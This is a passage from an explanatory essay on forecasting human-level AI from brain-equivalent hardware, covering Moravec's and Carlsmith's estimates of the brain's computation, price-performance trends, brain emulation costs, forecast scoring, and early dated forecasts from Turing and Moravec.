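# Brain-equivalent hardware and the forecasting of AI: the track record, and whether the future can be predicted

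## What a hardware forecast of AI claims

In a hardware forecast of artificial intelligence (AI), the forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does and when computers will be able to do as much, then expects human-level AI at about that time. Human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people. One of the best-known examples is *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He estimated that a computer would need to carry out 100 trillion instructions per second to do the brain's job, and predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach that speed in the 2020s. He reasoned that a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only once it cost less than a human.

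The argument behind such a forecast has three premises:

1. The brain premise: doing what the brain does takes C operations per second.
2. The hardware premise: a machine at a stated price will reach C in year T.
3. The software premise: suitable software will exist soon after the hardware does.

If all three hold, human-level AI arrives at about T. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), follows the same steps in order and argues that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

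### Units, prices and dates

Moravec measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions (basic program steps) per second, and put the brain at 100 million MIPS. More recent authors prefer FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a computer does in a second. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, but Katja Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, used a rule of thumb from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that equates 2.3 million MIPS with about 10^12 FLOP/s (a one with twelve zeros). By that rule, Moravec's figure for the brain is something like 3 or 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, which is some thirty times higher.

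Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives it in FLOP/s per dollar, adjusted for inflation, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run much of AI. Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Writers often use the name for price-performance as well, though price-performance has not grown at a constant rate. Moravec thought that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts the doubling time for GPUs at roughly 2.5 years.

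With these quantities the hardware date is a matter of arithmetic. If a given sum buys a speed P in year T₀, and that speed doubles every d years, then

T = T₀ + d × log₂(C / P).

According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. His target was a million times higher, or about twenty doublings. Computers would reach it in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's forecast of the "2020s" is in the middle of that range. The 1997 computers cost a few thousand dollars, however, so a $1,000 computer would reach the target a doubling or two later.

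Because the date depends on the logarithm of C, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's C shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years at those rates. But the uncertainty about C is much larger than that. Carlsmith found budgets from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and crossing that range takes about thirteen doublings, or some 27 years at one every two years.

### Right about the hardware, wrong about the AI

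The formula does not account for software. Carlsmith calls this the basic objection to forecasts like Moravec's, and adds that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, both recognised the objection and offered further arguments to answer it.

Using 2015 prices and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Grace found that brain-equivalent hardware cost about $3 an hour, less than the US minimum wage. But nobody had software that could make such hardware do a person's job. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that brain-equivalent hardware would cost less than a worker by 2015, and still have been wrong to conclude that human-level AI would exist by then.

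Moravec argued for the software premise from history. In *Power and Presence* he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". By his account, AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, when the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups cut their spending on each machine about as fast as computing got cheaper. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

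Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, a forecaster learns next to nothing about when AI will arrive from the price of computers. The history of the 1-MIPS decades is decent evidence that too little computing holds AI back, but it doesn't settle whether AI follows promptly once there is enough computing, as the software premise asserts.

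In an interview summarised by the Chinese news site Huxiu in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec judged AI to be broadly on the track he had predicted, but conceded a mistake about the form the software would take. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, and had not foreseen neural networks that learn their abilities from data. He may have been surprised only by the extent of the learning, since he was already writing in 1998 that the larger robot programs learned most of their content from examples.

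### Three thresholds

"When computers match the brain" can refer to at least three events, and they may lie decades apart.

One milestone is the first supercomputer to reach C. Moravec thought in 1998 that the largest machines were within a factor of a hundred of his target and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He did not expect AI to follow, arguing that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's 10^15 and about ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

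Another is the first affordable machine to reach C, and its date depends on what counts as affordable. Moravec's $1,000 is a purchase price. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) instead uses the cost of running a human brain, which is a much easier test to meet if that cost is taken to be what a person earns. Even on the $1,000 test, the hardware may now have arrived. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 then buys about 9 × 10^13 operations per second. This is above Moravec's converted figure, in the decade he named, and about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The calculation is generous, since it uses peak speeds at low precision and counts the price of a share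 of a chip but not the rest of the computer.

The remaining threshold is enough computation to train the software. Developers train a modern AI system by running it on a very large number of examples and adjusting it repeatedly, rather than by writing out its abilities as instructions. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system for any one task. For example, DeepMind trained its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero on about 5 million games. Forecasters measure training compute as a total, in FLOP, rather than as a speed.

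Hardware that could run a brain-equivalent program would be far too slow to train the largest AI models. Our World in Data calculates that one high-end graphics card, the RTX 3090, would complete 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP if it ran at full capacity for a year. That is about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which matches a brain by Moravec's measure, but the card would need some 420,000 years to do the computation xAI used to train Grok 3. The gap remains large with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. A machine running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 16,000 years to do the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

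Moravec anticipated part of this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would train programs once and copy them into many robots. He could not predict from his price curve when anyone would have enough computation for the training, because that depends on how much someone is willing to spend. The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), while the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew only about 1.5-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Developers made up the difference mostly by using more chips and running them for longer.

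Training also changes the software premise. As Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. A forecaster who estimates how much training a human-level system would need is therefore also estimating some of the difficulty of the software, though the estimate may be badly wrong.

### How to score a forecast

The hardware date and the AI date should be judged separately. Moravec's hardware date was the 2020s, but he expected human-level AI later. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded by Elon University, he named 2040 as the year by which "there will be no job people can do better than robots". In the 1998 article he expected machines to overtake the last human skills "within another half century", so by about 2048. In his version of the software premise, "soon after" therefore meant something like ten to twenty-five years.

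A forecast of when hardware will match the brain is easy to check if it states a price and C, the computing power the brain requires, since anyone can look up how much computing power $1,000 buys. Without a stated C, the forecast may be impossible to check even after the date has passed. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later. Even whether it already existed was uncertain, because nobody knows how much computing power the brain requires.

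A forecast that names a single year can be scored by the number of years it missed by, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A probability does, and it is usually marked with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. They then concluded, from estimates by the evaluation organisation METR, that the factor was about 1.7. If that is correct, the forecast scores above 0.92. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

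One bad score proves little, because events with a 4% chance happen about one time in 25. We need to know whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Checking that takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so AI dates alone can't establish calibration, and the evidence has to come from the forecaster's other predictions.

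Many AI dates, including Moravec's 2040, are also not yet due. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%, so well-informed people still treat the outcome as open. Counting failures among expired forecasts is therefore misleading. Until human-level AI exists, all of them will be misses, regardless of who made them or how, and the count leaves out the forecasts that may still prove right.

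### Two senses of "unpredictable"

The claim that nobody can predict AI can mean two things. The first is that prediction is hard in practice, because estimates of the brain's computing power are rough, and trends and budgets change. This difficulty is a matter of degree, and track records help measure it. Better data might reduce the errors, and forecasters can acknowledge those that remain by giving a wide range of dates.

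Or they may mean that prediction is impossible in principle. On this view, best known from the philosopher Karl Popper, no method could predict the growth of knowledge, however good the data. The track record cannot settle the question, because bad methods could explain a poor record and luck could explain a few good forecasts, so one has to examine the argument itself. It also matters which predictions the argument rules out, because predicting the price of a chip is different from predicting the content of a discovery that no one has made. If the argument applies to hardware forecasts at all, it applies most clearly to their premise about software.

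Most other evidence bears on one premise more than the others. Past predictions of when AI would arrive and surveys of experts test the conclusion and the judgement of the people who drew it, but they don't show which premise was wrong. Measurements of how much AI systems improve with more computing test the software premise. Price records test the hardware premise, and trials of forecasting methods on other technologies indicate how far to trust a trend extrapolated decades beyond its data. The only evidence on the brain premise comes from neuroscience and analogy with machines, and no one has yet measured C.

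## Estimates of how much computation the brain performs

Researchers have to infer C from quantities they can measure, such as the brain's number of cells, how often they fire and how much energy they use. Carlsmith (2020) tried four such inferences, with advice from more than thirty experts, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full report behind the figures quoted above.

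He was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, and he explains that choice with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only example to study is an old bridge nearby. If it is made of brick, you can count its bricks and know that many would be enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. But asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes little sense unless you first say what you want to know.

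If C is a sufficient amount of computation, the hardware date is the year after which a lack of speed can no longer be the obstacle. Efficient software might need less computation and so arrive sooner. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, but real machines often fall short on both.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to synapses, the junctions between neurons, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates how much arithmetic is needed to model this signalling closely enough to reproduce what the brain does.

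The brain has around 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, and budgets 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes at synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith assumes a much lower average firing rate than several earlier authors, who used 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can exceed. The brain's limited energy supply supports a lower average. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he put the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.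 If the true average is nearer 10, which Carlsmith thinks possible but unlikely, the top of his range rises tenfold.

The simplest model, in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, takes one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because estimates of how much information a synapse stores are only a few bits. His upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike leaves room for complications. For example, Sarpeshkar (2010) assigns 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

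The receiving neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire, and the cost of that depends on how faithfully one models the cell:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit common in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns, updated every millisecond | 10,000 | 10^15 |
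| The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 10^17 |

Both calculations give a range of 10^13 to 10^17, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Carlsmith says he didn't analyse the parts independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and then noted how much an extra factor of ten or a hundred would cover.

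Carlsmith fits learning into the same range. The known candidates for how the brain learns need little extra computation, though it may well use a method nobody has thought of. Gradient descent, the method that trains most modern neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, and many of the changes involved in the brain's learning happen slowly or rarely. Carlsmith adds no computation for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells or the activity of the brain's non-neuronal cells. He thinks these are too slow, imprecise or uncommon to add much arithmetic, though he doesn't deny that they matter. He admits that he is largely deferring to what most computational neuroscientists study.

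The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps per second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, so the low end of this range equals the high end of Carlsmith's.

Evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single large neuron from the cortex. They needed a seven-layer network to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twenty thousand times the top of his range. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effects of one type of receptor from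 the model neuron, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough, which suggests that the receptor was responsible for most of the difficulty.

Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the job, and they were imitating another model rather than a living cell. Also, a system that takes a lot of computation to imitate can't necessarily do that much computation itself. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a real neuron of this type a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

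Much of the dispute concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Some of them process signals before passing them on. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the report, argued that their branching shape limits how much computation this can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a final non-linear step (one that does more than add) takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more such branches than inputs, the total can grow at most about elevenfold. But both models in this comparison process every input at every time step. Relative to an estimate that counts computation only for spikes, a hundred branches that each need updating every millisecond could raise the total a hundredfold.

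The approach may also overcount. Carlsmith tries it on a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, without using knowledge of how the chip works. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and its clock ticks 10^9 times a second, so at one FLOP per transistor per tick it would seem to perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because transistors are the wrong level for describing what the chip does, and neurons and synapses could be the wrong level for the brain. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, in which case modeling each neuron would be wasteful.

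Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. The chip example shows how large an error can come from modelling a system at the wrong level of detail, but it doesn't show how large the error is for the brain, or that it would be an overestimate. A model that left out something essential would underestimate the computation needed, and might not work at all.

### Scaling up from the eye

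Moravec took a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, worked out how much computation that job required, and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. This approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, avoided the question of which biological details matter.

The part was the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes it, the retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

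100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

This leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so his figure depends on someone writing them.

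Moravec saw some support for his estimate of 100 million MIPS in a calculation about memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers had long had about one megabyte for every MIPS. But one byte per synapse was a guess, and he said the ratio in computers reflected what customers liked to buy.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. Moravec estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons gives a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12. He preferred to scale by volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected in 1998 that the two tissues differ too much for volume to be a fair comparison, and preferred to count neurons. Scaling by synapses gives a higher total than scaling by volume, as much as 10^15.

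The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in the light. One way to take in such abilities without listing them is to train a neural network to predict the spikes that a real retina sends in response to natural images. Carlsmith worked out the cost of two networks of this kind:

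- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on salamander retinas. It takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, but many cells can share most of that work. If 2,500 cells share it, each costs about 10^7 FLOP/s, and the retina's million output cells cost 10^13.
- Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate retinas. Their network takes about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share this, so he charged the full amount to each one and arrived at 10^14 for the retina.

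Multiplying these figures by 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The multiplier depends on whether one scales by neurons, volume, energy or synapses. Estimates from the functional method therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Much of that gap arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed for a useful task, while the networks have to reproduce the retinal cells' exact output. The networks' size also reflects their designers' choices, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 can sort ten photographs a second into 1,000 categories, with roughly human accuracy on a standard test, using about 10^10 FLOP/s. That is around half of what the salamander network needs for 2,500 cells viewing a black-and-white picture 50 pixels wide. Carlsmith takes the high figures for the networks as weak evidence that his range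 of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the image classifier by treating it as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex. This requires guessing what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images, and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match people fully. If the share is 10% and the classifier needs to be ten times bigger, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. With 1% and a hundredfold increase, it is 10^15 to 10^16. He compares such questions to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and wonders whether they have answers.

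### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers something closer to a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. The brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 kelvins:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

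An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. The most efficient digital multiplier designs erase about 500 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

However, nobody knows whether the brain works by anything like FLOPs. In theory, a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, if each step preserves enough information to be reversed. Simulating such a machine on an ordinary computer could take more FLOP/s than the energy limit seems to allow. Several experts told Carlsmith that this was unlikely to matter for the brain, because its parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum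 energy for erasing a bit. Not everyone he asked agreed, and he calls the limit plausible but not airtight.

The last method infers the brain's computation from its internal communication. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain passes signals between its parts, using a measure that computer scientists apply to supercomputers. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as those machines, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That assumption is bold, because engineers choose the ratio to suit the programs their customers run. Carlsmith reports the figure without vetting it.

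Carlsmith concludes from this evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he sees less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. These are the judgements of one careful reader, who trained as a philosopher. He warns that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

### Older figures and the choice of detail

Most earlier writers multiplied the number of cells or synapses by a firing rate. The mathematician John von Neumann (1958) multiplied 10^10 nerve cells by about 14 impulses per second and got 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second. His figure is so low largely because he counted cells instead of synapses. Ralph Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. He also made estimates from the energy that spikes use, which gave about 2 × 10^15, and from the retina,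 which gave 10^12 to 10^14.

Ray Kurzweil gave several estimates in his 2005 book. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises it, he thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions. For a full emulation, he estimated 10^19 by allowing 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse. He also scaled up from a program that locates sounds and got 10^14.

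Many of these estimates lie within a factor of a hundred or so of 10^15, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Carlsmith points out that the estimates based on synapses share one method and differ mainly in how many synapses and spikes they assume, so an error in the method would affect them all. Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17, for instance, assumed 100 spikes per second. With one spike per second, his calculation would have given about 2.5 × 10^15.

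Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took a different approach in their roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain in software. Instead of defending one number, they estimated the cost of modelling the brain at successive levels of detail. Carlsmith quotes these levels among others:

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
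| The metabolome, the small molecules of each cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, almost entirely because of disagreement about what can be left out. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants expected the necessary level to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. That is well above Carlsmith's range, but they had a more demanding goal. Copying a particular brain requires preserving much of how it works, which is unnecessary for a machine that only has to do the same tasks. The entries are also inexact. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the table, since 10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP each, updated 1,000 times a second, would need 10^19.

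### What brain simulations need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), published seventeen years after the roadmap, still calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. It offers two models as reference points, neither of which can form lasting memories. In the simpler model, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments that obey the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and use temporarily strengthens or weakens the synapses.

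The accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that emulating a mouse brain requires about 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Emulating a human brain would require about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

The human total is ten thousand times Carlsmith's best guess, but much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how often synapses are updated. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a simulation that updates every neuron and synapse, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. At that rate, 10^15 synapses need 10^19 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. They also calculate that if the program worked on a synapse only when a spike arrived, as Carlsmith assumes, the computation required would fall by a few orders of magnitude. That would lower the human total to roughly 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.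 Few simulation programs work this way yet, and the savings may shrink in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

Processing speed may no longer be the main constraint. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on simulating the whole human brain, the bottlenecks are memory capacity and how fast data can move to and from memory and between chips. The paper adds that no existing technology could simulate a nearly whole human brain with realistic structure faster than real time, and that most simulations run slower. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar view of the bottleneck and attribute it to uneven improvement in hardware. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but over the same period the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, closing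 a tenfold shortfall takes about four years for processing speed and nearly fourteen for the links.

Moravec's ratio of memory to speed no longer holds either. Japan's Earth Simulator had about 0.25 bytes of memory per FLOP/s in 2004, while El Capitan, an American supercomputer that came into service twenty years later, has about 0.003. Forecasts based only on the price of FLOP/s will therefore tend to date brain simulation too early. The problem may be less serious for AI systems that don't copy the brain's wiring, since their designers can arrange the computation to suit the hardware.

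Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 GPUs, but nobody has the data to make such a model resemble an actual brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The roundworm *C. elegans* is also difficult to simulate, even though it has only about 300 neurons, researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and one modern GPU can easily run a model of it. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and the cost of computing was not the main reason. The best models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours.

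### What the range does to a hardware date

A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's range still has to choose a number from it. That choice can move the hardware date by up to log₂(10,000) = 13.3 doublings, or the 27 years mentioned earlier.

Take the earlier figure of 9 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025. If that figure doubles every two years, and had been doing so before, the hardware date for a $1,000 machine depends on C as follows:

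| C in FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 2019 |
| 10^15 | Amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 2032 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 2046 |
| 10^19 | Human brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues | 2059 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith sees less than a 10% chance of needing more | 2072 |

Two people who agree about future computer prices could still disagree by a generation about when hardware will match the brain, because they differ on how much computation the brain performs. The size of the gap depends on how fast hardware improves. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 would correspond to 13 years if hardware improved twofold every year, and to 33 years if it did so every 2.5 years, the recent pace for GPUs.

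## Dated hardware forecasts from Turing to Kurzweil

Several forecasters since 1950 have predicted the year brain-equivalent hardware would arrive, and enough time has passed to check most of their hardware dates and a few of their AI dates.

### Turing's billion bits

The mathematician Alan Turing made a forecast about computer memory rather than speed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years people could program a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage to play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

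Turing cited estimates of 10^10 to 10^15 bits for the brain's storage and favoured the low end. He thought only a small fraction of it was used for higher kinds of thinking, so his machine could have less storage than a brain. He gave no price for the machine. He thought the hard part was the programming, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it.

Computers reached the memory size Turing forecast earlier than he predicted. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec noted that 100 million bits was common by 1985 and that larger systems had several billion by 1995. Software that could pass Turing's test took much longer. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had fooled 33% of its judges, which literally met Turing's criterion but impressed few researchers. Cameron Jones and Benjamin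 Bergen reported a better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

Turing's date for the imitation game was therefore about 25 years too early, and his storage estimate was probably far too low. Llama 3.1, another model that Jones and Bergen tested, also did well. Its 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, or 6,500 times Turing's figure, though a smaller model might have done well enough. Holding a convincing five-minute chat is much less than human-level AI, for which Turing gave no date.

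### Moravec's changing machine

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec explains why he revised his forecast several times. In the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got about 10^12 per second. In a 1974 write-up, he imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, an Apollo-scale effort that would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for that. He then proposed a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people would work as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs.

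By the mid-1980s, even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely to Hans Moravec. He made a new estimate of the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, got 10^13 calculations per second, and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10^14 because he now scaled by volume instead of by number of neurons. But computing costs had started to fall faster, so he expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

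Between 1974 and 1988, his forecast date for the hardware moved from about 1984 to the 2020s. It then stayed there, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold. The early postponements had more to do with money than with chip performance. Nobody bought a supercomputer to build an artificial person, although supercomputers did reach 10^12 operations per second in the late 1990s, about when he had said they could.

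Moravec's recollections are milder than what he wrote at the time. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that his 1978 article had called for billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But in the 1978 version of the essay on his website, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that a machine nearly as good as the laboratory's PDP-10 cost $1,000, and that a million of them, costing a billion dollars in total, should match a brain. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so the same power would cost a million dollars by the late 1980s.

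That forecast was about fifteen years too early. The US government's order for a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second, to be installed in 2000, cost $8.5 million for each 10^12 operations per second. A cluster of Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech in 2004 cost about $600,000 for the same computing power. Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), from the same year as the early forecast, was more cautious. It predicted that by the twenty-first century a $10 million computer would be powerful enough for someone to program it to human equivalence. Given the price in 2000, this was right almost to the year, by his estimate at the time of the brain's computing power.

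The price in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, also differs from the one he gave later. The 1998 preface and the 2004 account both have a $10,000 computer. In the book he estimated that, on the existing trend, a $10 million supercomputer would do 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do as much by 2030. The conflict is small, because those figures imply that the price falls tenfold about every five years. A $10,000 machine would then arrive around 2025, which fits his later "2020 or 2030", so he seems to have remembered a different point on the same trend.

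### What did he predict in 1988?

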